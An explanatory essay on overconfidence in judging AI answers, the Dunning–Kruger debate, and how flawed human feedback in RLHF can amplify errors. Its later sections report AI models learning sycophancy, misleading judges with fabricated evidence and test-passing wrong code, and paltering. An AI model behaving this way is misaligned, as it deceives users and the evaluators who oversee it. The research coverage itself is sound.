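This is the most direct evidence here that an AI answer can raise people's confidence in themselves. But the question was "How confident were you in planning this event?", and people who had received help may have counted it in their rating. To find out whether people mistook the AI's knowledge for their own, researchers would need to ask them how well they could plan the next event alone. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier evidence that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things.

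### When following the AI is reasonable

If someone can't tell whether a particular answer is right, they should follow an adviser that is right more often than they are. Shaw and Nave agree, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the AI is more accurate.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool as an explanation for their results. Their design shows that following the AI was a mistake, but not that participants had reason to expect this. People who are used to chatbots being right might reasonably have expected the same here. When the researchers put the six film questions to ChatGPT-5.5 in July 2026, five of its answers were acceptable under their scoring key. Copying those answers would have scored 83%, three times what people scored without AI.

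Rejecting an AI's answers also has a cost, because people sometimes reject right ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the AI rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If the AI is right with probability r, rejecting answers at those rates improves accuracy only if

0.202 × (1 − r) > 0.073 × r,

which means that r must be below about 0.73. This assumes that people find the right answer every time they reject a wrong one, so the real limit is lower. The AI in the experiment was right about half of the time, so people benefited from rejecting some of its answers. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same people would do better to accept everything.

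People sometimes reject too much AI advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their accuracy was at most 64%, compared with 75% if they had accepted all of the advice.

In another experiment, people who resisted bad advice were not necessarily better at recognising it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17 points among non-experts on an art task and by 7 points among professionals on a dermatology task. On the art task, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them may have distrusted all of its advice.

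The case for deferring to an AI depends on knowing roughly how often it is right, and people may not learn this from experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which they told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for a wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

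Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their trust in the AI, but not enough. On the last question, 95% adopted the AI's answer if it had been right every time before, and 61% did so even if it had been wrong every time. In a second experiment without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, even though students rated the consistently wrong AI as making more errors than the consistently right one.

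Across all the students in the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Jones and colleagues had chosen the questions on which students were least sure, which left the most room for confidence to rise. When they instead chose questions that students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and gave no feedback, the AI still talked 38% of students out of the right answer if it had been right earlier and 48% if it had been wrong. That difference could easily be chance.

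*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which people followed wrong advice far less often. Teams of experienced players agreed on an answer before they saw suggestions from two AI systems, then decided whether to change it. The suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases, and they missed correct help in 3.9%. The players were experts, worked in teams and had to commit to an answer first, so we can't tell from the tournament which of these protected them. But the result is a reason not to treat 80% as the normal rate at which people accept an AI's mistakes.

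Everyday harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on 5% of the questions people ask, and they accept 80% of those errors, they accept a wrong answer on 4 questions in 100. How much this matters depends on what they would have answered without the AI and how serious a mistake would be, and a film quiz or a set of puzzles can't measure either. People may also accept more than 80% of errors when errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

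## Are the worst detectors the most overconfident?

Most of the overconfidence figures so far are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who make the most mistakes also overrate themselves the most. Psychologists call that pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect, and researchers have reported it among people judging false news and AI-made faces. Critics have argued for more than twenty years that the pattern is a statistical artifact that reveals little about self-knowledge.

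### The original claim

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people who lack a skill carry a "dual burden". They make mistakes, and they fail to notice them because noticing takes the same skill. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence. Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar. Students who scored in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

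Weak students were also worse at judging other people's work, which is closer to checking a chatbot's answers. Some weeks after the grammar test, students from the top and bottom quarters graded five of their classmates' papers. The top students' grades correlated with the real scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The bottom students did not lower their opinion of their own papers after seeing the better ones.

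One of the tests had 20 logic questions of the kind used in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The bottom and top quarters of students gave almost the same estimates of how many they had got right, 14.2 and 14.0 on average, but the bottom quarter had actually got 9.6 right and the top quarter 16.9.

### Why the usual graph can't prove it

Suppose that everyone puts themselves at the 60th percentile, whatever their skill:

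| | Bottom quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual percentile (average) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Self-rating | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Error | +47.5 | +22.5 | −2.5 | −27.5 |

The bottom quarter overrates itself by 47.5 points, and the top quarter underrates itself by 27.5. A graph of these numbers would look much like the 1999 graphs, even though the self-ratings in this example are unrelated to skill and nobody has more insight into their own ability than anyone else.

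Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a purely statistical effect would produce errors of the same size at both ends, whereas their weakest students misjudged themselves by much more than their strongest. But the errors in the table are also unequal, simply because people rate themselves at 60 rather than 50. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, found that the errors at the two ends became equal once they removed this tendency, known as the better-than-average effect, from their data.

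If people rated themselves below average instead, the best performers would seem to have the least insight. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) reports that Burson and colleagues produced this reversal with a very hard quiz. The worst performers rated themselves fairly accurately, while the best greatly underrated themselves. The dual burden doesn't explain why a harder quiz should give weak performers better insight.

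Luck adds to the problem through regression to the mean. Suppose two people would each average 12 out of 20 over many tests, and both guess that they scored 12 on this one. One is lucky and scores 14, while the other is unlucky and scores 10. The low scorer seems to have overestimated by 2 and the high scorer to have underestimated by 2, although they are equally able and judge their ability equally well. The apparent difference comes from using one score both to rank people and to measure how far off their guesses were, a mistake McIntosh and Della Sala call double-dipping.

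### Tests that try to get round the problem

Researchers can deal with luck by ranking people on one test and measuring how far they misjudge their scores on another. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022), a reply to critics, cites a study by Feld and colleagues that ranked economics students by their earlier grades, then compared their estimates of an exam result with their actual results. The effect was smaller but still present, so luck on the exam can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't establish the dual burden, because if everyone rates themselves at the 60th percentile, the weakest students will overrate themselves most whichever test is used to rank them.

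Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested whether self-estimates follow real ability less closely among the least able, as they should if low ability impairs insight. General optimism would not produce this pattern. If it exists, the line on a plot of self-estimates against ability should bend, and the points should scatter more widely at the low end. They found neither in their data on intelligence. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, replies that the even scatter probably came from the way they had recoded people's self-ratings, so it is weak evidence against the effect.

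A more direct test is to measure how well people judge each of their answers. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) had 151 students and graduates solve 48 visual puzzles, which set their skill level, and then another 90, rating their confidence after each. Weaker solvers' confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. Kruger and Dunning would predict this, but low skill makes confidence a poorer guide even in people who monitor themselves well. The M-ratio, a measure of self-monitoring that corrects for this effect, was unrelated to skill.

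Weaker solvers were also less confident than strong ones. The familiar graph still appeared, and the researchers attributed it overwhelmingly to the differences in scores. Ninety judgments per person give only a rough estimate of M-ratio, so they could have missed a modest link between M-ratio and skill. The finding that weaker solvers were less confident doesn't depend on that measure.

McIntosh and Della Sala describe an earlier experiment in which people pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen. The least accurate people overestimated their success the most. The researchers then gave the less accurate people bigger dots and the more accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The less accurate people were still worse at telling their hits from their misses, but they no longer overestimated more than the others, so their poorer insight hadn't caused the earlier overestimation.

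### What defenders reply

The last experiment in the 1999 paper may be the best evidence for the dual burden. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems, taught a random half how to solve such problems, and then had everyone mark which of their original answers were right. Training helped weak students see how badly they had done. The scores were fixed before the training, so regression to the mean can't explain the change.

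Dunning cites two more studies, by Jansen and colleagues, each with over 3,500 people. The participants' self-estimates best fitted a statistical model in which poor performers were worse at judging whether each answer was right. Dunning also describes a resuscitation test that 36 of 95 medical students failed. Only three of the 36 knew they had failed before they saw a video of themselves.

Both sides can accept that weak performers are worse at spotting their own errors. They disagree about whether this is why weak performers overestimate their scores. The training experiment is good evidence that weak performers miss their own errors, but it is less decisive about why they overestimate, because teaching students the right method also gave them new information about how hard the problems were.

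Dunning also argues that misconceptions make people overconfident, and this argument matters more for detecting AI errors. Asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people answer £200 because they assume that it grows by the same amount each year. The right answer is £265. People who hold this wrong theory are quite sure of their answer, unlike people with no theory, who know that they don't know. Dunning reports that the effect is largest where people have such misconceptions. Someone with a mistaken idea of what a fake looks like is overconfident for the same reason.

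### The most confident judges of AI faces

The best-known claim of a Dunning–Kruger effect in spotting AI-made media comes from Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*. They showed 124 White Americans 100 faces each, all of White people. Half the faces were photographs and half were generated by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Participants called 66% of the AI faces human, but only 51% of the real ones. They were right about 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

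Miller and colleagues report that the people who made the most errors were the most confident. This held for AI faces, where errors and confidence had a correlation of 0.39. For human faces, the correlation was −0.24, so more confident people tended to make fewer errors.

This experiment avoids the double-dipping problem because the researchers did not subtract scores from self-ratings. But the two correlations could arise if confident people answered "human" more often. Suppose two people can't tell AI faces from real ones, and one answers "human" to 40% of all the faces while the other does so for 70%. The second person makes more errors on AI faces (70% against 40%) and fewer on real ones (30% against 60%). If the second person is also the more confident, both correlations follow, even though each person is right half the time.

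Miller and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between confidence and errors across all the faces. If people's average confidence was about the same for both kinds of face, the correlation is around 0.17. That is in the direction they claim, but it is weak and, with 124 people, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Their second piece of evidence is that meta-d', a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, correlated with d' at 0.48, and 51% of participants had negative values of both. McIntosh and colleagues' argument applies here, because meta-d' normally rises and falls with skill even when people monitor themselves equally well. Dividing meta-d' by d' would not help much, because many participants had a d' close to zero.

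A negative d' means that people noticed a real difference between the faces but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Miller and colleagues found that participants misread cues such as familiarity and proportion. A person who takes a familiar-looking face as a sign of a real human will be most confident about the most familiar-looking faces, which are the ones the generator is best at making. Their confidence correctly follows the strength of the cue, but the cue is misleading, as in the compound-interest mistake.

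Such mistakes depend on the images. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people called non-White AI faces human about as often as non-White real ones (50.5% and 51.3%). About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, which may have made its White faces unusually convincing. Ivory and colleagues used a newer generator and faces of several races, and their participants did not find synthetic faces more convincing than real ones.

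### Which detection results hold up

Dunning cites the YouGov surveys by Lyons and colleagues as an example of the effect in false news. These surveys are very open to the statistical objection. Respondents rated themselves at the 69th percentile on average, so those in the bottom quarter would have overrated themselves by an average of about 56 points even if the ratings had been random.

Correlations between confidence and accuracy avoid this problem. These correlations were mostly close to zero in the deepfake experiments described earlier. For news headlines, high general confidence was associated with worse judgment in only one of Banerjee and colleagues' two samples.

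Poor detectors generally seem about as confident as good ones, which is enough to make them the most overconfident. If two people are both 77% sure on average, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, the first is overconfident by 7 points and the second by 27. Dunning is right that this gap exists whatever its cause, and that it can do harm. But there is little evidence that poor detectors feel surer than good ones, so someone who sounds very confident is not especially likely to be a poor detector.

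### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The Dunning–Kruger pattern may change when people answer questions with an AI's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 LSAT logic problems beside a ChatGPT window and required them to send it at least one prompt per problem. On average, participants thought they had got 16.5 right, but they had got 13.0. The 3,543 people whom Jansen and colleagues had tested without AI averaged 9.5.

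News coverage has emphasised that the Dunning–Kruger effect vanished. In Dolan (2025), *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, low and high performers inflate their scores by similar amounts. The averages that Fernandes and colleagues report show a clear difference:

| | Bottom group | Second group | Third group | Top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 110 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
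| Correct answers, out of 20 | 10.8 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Estimated correct answers | 15.3 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| Overestimation | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

What vanished was a term in a statistical model. The model gives each person a skill θ and sets

share correct = Φ(θ), estimated share correct = Φ((θ + b)/σ),

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion. The bias b raises everyone's estimate. When the noise σ is above 1, estimates depend less on skill, and Fernandes and colleagues count this, together with a positive bias, as a Dunning–Kruger effect. They estimated σ at 1.78 for the people without AI and 1.01 for those with it. But even when σ is 1, the model predicts more overestimation among low scorers, because people near the top of the scale have less room to guess too high. With the estimated bias of 0.45, someone who gets 54% right overestimates by about 3.4 questions,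 and someone who gets 80% right by about 2.0.

A second experiment had its own comparison group and promised people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. After exclusions, it had 452 participants:

| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated correct answers | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimation | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Type-2 ROC area | 0.61 | 0.62 |
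| Noise (σ) | 1.53 | 1.13 |

People using ChatGPT and people working alone both overestimated their scores on a 20-question test by almost four questions. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups. So the experiment gives no sign that AI made self-assessment worse overall, though the AI users had less room to overestimate. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

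In both groups, the weakest quarter overestimated themselves more than the strongest quarter did, but the difference was about half as large with ChatGPT (0.73 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 without it). One likely reason is that ChatGPT made people's scores more alike. The standard deviation of scores was 2.4 with AI and 3.6 without it. If every AI user had had the same 67% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.1, so there was little difference in skill among the AI users that their self-estimates could fail to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may have left people equally skilled but still unaware of how they had done.

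Much of the AI users' error seems to have come from overestimating ChatGPT. After the first experiment, participants guessed that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 of the problems right on its own, but it averaged 13.7 in 100 test runs. They overestimated it by about four questions, slightly more than they overestimated themselves. Most had relied on it heavily, and 59% described copying in the questions and trusting the answers. People who copy answers from a tool they believe is right 89% of the time will naturally expect a similar score.

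In both experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20), and they scored no better. Their understanding was self-reported, so the link may only mean that some people rate themselves highly on both questions.

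## What happens when overconfident judges train a model?

Developers train models to produce the kinds of answers that paid judges approve of, so a judge who accepts a wrong answer can affect everyone who uses the next model, while a ChatGPT user who copies a wrong answer mostly harms their own work. If judges regularly miss a certain kind of error and don't know it, training can make that error more common.

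### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually has three steps. Judges first compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which predicts these choices and can score any new answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it more often produces answers with high scores. This last step uses the reward model's scores instead of human ratings because training needs far more ratings than people could give.

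Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the formula that most developers use to turn choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a judge prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Only the difference between the scores matters. If they are equal, the formula predicts that judges will choose each answer half of the time. If judges choose answer 1 in 80% of comparisons, its score must be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a false answer that judges prefer gets the higher score.

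In the last step, developers limit how far the language model can move from its starting point, because the scores become less reliable as its answers grow less like the ones that judges compared. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score),

where β is the strength of the training. Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

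### Random errors and shared errors

Judges get tired and sometimes stop reading. Liu and colleagues represent this with a judge who either considers a comparison carefully or tosses a coin. Suppose judges choose answer 1 in 80% of the comparisons they consider carefully, but toss a coin 40% of the time. Overall, they choose answer 1 in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of comparisons. The difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but answer 1 still scores higher. Developers would need roughly three to four times as many comparisons to be equally sure of the ranking.

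The cost of random errors may be small when there are plenty of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the improvement a model can gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the model can move. They proved that random errors in the comparisons leave the form of this law unchanged, and it also fitted their experiments with noisy labels, in which a large reward model played the part of the human judges. Because of the logarithm, the improvement changes slowly. If errors made a million comparisons worth only 300,000, the formula taken at face value would put the loss at less than 5%.

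Enough random error still destroys the information in the labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed some of the labels in a public collection of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random. But the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the answers were improving. Smaller amounts of error barely changed the usual measure of a reward model, how often it predicts the judges' choices. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points.

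Sometimes a judge or an automatic test accepts or rejects each answer on its own instead of comparing two. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the outcome then depends on J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. In their simplest model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η J p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and the judge's errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a model on Python problems and deliberately added errors to the rewards. For the reader of the 100 chatbot answers, J is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so a model trained on that reader's verdicts should still improve.

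This reassuring result assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. If some wrong answers are more convincing than others, training can make the convincing ones more common, and the false acceptance rate will rise. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that both acceptance rates may drift during training.

Errors that judges share do not average out. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose judges prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another. If the reward model fits the judges' choices perfectly, it scores agreement 0.41 higher than correction. If the original model agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time, the training formula raises this to 39% when β, the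 weight on the reward, is 1 and to 76% when β is 5. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the judges' 60% preference more precisely.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same procedure can therefore make a model more honest where judges prefer honest answers.

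Judges may prefer answers that agree with the user because they seem more supportive, or because the judges share the user's mistake. Overconfidence matters most in the second case. Like the people who get compound interest wrong, these judges may feel too sure to hesitate.

### When approval favours the worse model

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models assessed by the same judges. Model A is right more often, while Model B is more persuasive.

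| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers that judges accept | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that judges accept | 60% | 85% |
| Overall approval | 81% | 91% |

A model's approval rate is its share of right answers times the true acceptance rate, plus its share of wrong answers times the false acceptance rate. For Model A this is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, and for Model B it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. Training on approval therefore favours Model B, even though that model is wrong a third more often.

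Even if Model A never made a mistake, judges would approve only 90% of its answers, because they reject one right answer in ten. Its approval would still be lower than Model B's. If Model A instead became as persuasive as Model B, with no change in accuracy, its approval would rise to 92%. In this example, becoming more persuasive raises approval more than becoming perfectly accurate, and it may also be easier.

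Careless judges would do less harm here than judges who can be persuaded. If judges could always tell right answers from wrong ones but decided 40% of their verdicts by coin toss, they would approve 62% of Model A's answers and 56% of Model B's. Those approval rates would be low, but the judges would still rank the models correctly.

Judges who have doubts can decline to rate an answer, look something up or ask an expert, but judges who feel sure have no reason to. Suppose an expert who is always right rechecks every acceptance that the judges doubt. Mistaken acceptances account for 18 points of Model A's approval and 34 points of Model B's. Model A would overtake Model B only if the judges doubted more than 62.5% of their mistaken acceptances. The programmers who judged assertions were about as confident when wrong as when right, so their doubts would have done little to help an expert find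 the mistakes.

### An experiment with paid judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to show this happening with human judges. The team trained small language models with RLHF and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after training.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for difficult problems. The judges were ten students, mostly of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.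 In both tasks, the researchers had removed candidates who were careless or inaccurate during practice. The judges did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

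| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the higher approval did not reflect better answers. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the difference. With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, worse than a coin toss. If about half of the answers were right, the judges must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, and once judges do that, training on their verdicts would make a model worse.

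Judges spent at least as much time checking answers after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and used more convincing fabricated evidence. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, which led judges to rely more on tests.

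When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF in general, caused most of the effect.

Judges also accepted wrong answers more confidently. On the passages, they more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the judges knew the problems were hard. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, because the payments discouraged judges from admitting uncertainty.

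The programming payments strongly encouraged judges to overstate their confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. A judge with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from choosing 75% and $2 from admitting they were unsure. On the passages, a correct verdict earned $3 and any other answer earned $1.50, whatever the stated confidence, so judges gained nothing by reporting their confidence accurately. The payments were the same before and after training, so they don't easily explain why confident mistakes became more common, but they make it impossible to tell how overconfident the judges were.

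### Flaws in the training

Much of the question-answering result may come from mistakes in how the researchers trained the models. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages, mostly stories, to a small fraction of their length before giving them to the language model. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text contained enough information to answer the question, and in about 86% to 88% of cases it did not.

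The code gave the reward models the question, the two possible answers and the argument to score, but none of the story. If a language model usually can't work out the right answer and its reward model can't check it, training can improve little except how convincing the language model sounds. The list of reward model inputs in the original paper's appendix also omits the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention the shortened stories.

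Chandna and colleagues fixed the setting that used the Chatbot Arena reward by giving both models the full story, replacing the language model with a newer one that could handle longer texts, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Because they changed several things at once, they also ran the newer model without restoring the missing text. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the learning, while the newer model or the instruction to reason first seems to have stopped the decline. The reward model in the task-specific setting, where false acceptance had risen from 41.0% to 65.1%, had the same problem, but they did not repair it. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody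 knows how often judges would accept the repaired model's wrong answers.

The original authors replied that the limits were realistic. They had deliberately withheld the long text from the reward model because a person with a few minutes can't check it, and many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They still regard the result as an example of unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts.

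Their reply is more convincing about hurried judges than about ordinary training. Even a hurried judge can look up part of the story, as the human judges in this experiment could, but the reward model had none of it. A developer who wanted accurate answers would not normally remove the information needed to give them.

The human results are still valid measurements of how people judged the answers they saw. They show that careful, paid judges can become much less accurate when training has made a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. For question-answering, they no longer show that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The programming result is less clear because the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not test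 how much this mattered.

They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some other evidence of this. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The experiment shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not that the evaluators were confident the answers were true.

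### Finding reliable judges and paying them

One remedy is to give more weight to judges who are usually right. Developers rarely know the right verdict on every comparison, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from how judges agree and disagree. The method starts with provisional verdicts, uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error, and then uses those error rates to improve the verdicts. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

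The result can overrule a majority. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and prefers answer 1, while two judges who are each right 60% of the time prefer answer 2. If the answers started out equally likely to be better and the judges err independently, the odds in favour of answer 1 are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1.

A simple vote would have chosen answer 2.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons by 227 judges. They trained a model directly on the judges' choices, without a separate reward model, and measured how often its answers beat those of an older version of GPT-4 on two benchmarks. They also tried removing the comparisons in which judges reported the least confidence.

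| Win rate | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all judges | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident labels removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimated reliability | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The reliability method did best on all three measures, but the gains were small. With other models and training methods, it occasionally did slightly worse than equal weighting. These benchmarks measure which answer an AI judge prefers, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean the answers are more accurate.

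The method can't correct a mistake that most judges share. If three judges fall for the same persuasive answer and a fourth does not, their agreement makes the three look reliable and the fourth careless. To avoid this, the developer needs to test judges on some answers whose correctness it has established another way. Even then, a judge who does well on ordinary answers may do badly on persuasive ones, so the test answers should come from the model being trained.

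Liu and colleagues consider how to pay judges for careful work. A company can compare a judge's choices with an expert's, or check whether the judge is consistent. Experts are a poor standard when people can reasonably prefer different answers, so Liu and colleagues favour checking consistency in some cases. They also compare a fixed bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Companies lose something under either scheme because they can't observe quality directly. With n checked comparisons, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus.

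In their model, poor work comes from a lack of effort, which pay can change. But pay can't give judges knowledge they lack, and a judge who finds a false argument convincing may accept it just as readily the second time. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a passage, yet still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Offering people money for correct answers did not make them better at detecting deepfakes either.

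### Weighting ratings by confidence

If judges are more often right when they feel sure, developers could give more weight to their confident ratings. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, people's confidence in their judgments of individual headlines was associated with better judgment, but their general confidence was not. A single confidence rating mixes the two, because someone who reports 90% confidence may have strong evidence about that answer or may report 90% for almost everything.

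Suppose one judge is usually 95% confident but reports 90% for a verdict, and a second judge is usually 70% confident but reports 85% for the opposite verdict. Weighting by the raw numbers favours the first judge, who is less sure than usual. Subtracting each judge's average gives −5 for the first and +15 for the second, so the second judge's verdict gets more weight. Dividing these differences by how much each judge's ratings normally vary also prevents a judge who uses the whole scale from having too much influence.

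Without this adjustment, people who are confident about everything have the most influence over training, and they are not usually better at the task. A cutoff on raw confidence also removes more labels from cautious judges than from bold ones. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues got mixed results from removing the least confident labels.

Some judges are more confident because they know more, and subtracting each judge's average confidence discards that information. Developers can recover it by measuring each judge's accuracy on answers the developers have already checked. They also need to compare judges on similar material, because a judge who happened to get easier answers would have good reason to be more confident.

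A single judge's confidence ratings can be compared directly with one another because they share the same habits. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model as the judge. Keeping only the 30% of its labels in which it was most confident raised the accuracy of a larger model trained on them from 67.4% to 72.3% on a set of comparisons about harmlessness, and from 66.8% to 70.1% on a set about helpfulness. Models trained on human labels scored about 66% on both. A judge's relative confidence can therefore be useful, though people's confidence may be less informative than this model's.

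Giving confident ratings more weight can do harm, even when the weights are properly adjusted, if a wrong answer makes judges feel surer than usual. After the model was trained, judges in Wen and colleagues' study accepted, with full confidence, more wrong answers about passages. Extra weight for those ratings would have rewarded the most convincing errors. Before using the weights, developers can check for this problem in a sample of highly confident ratings of answers from the model's latest version.

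### Ratings without a stable preference

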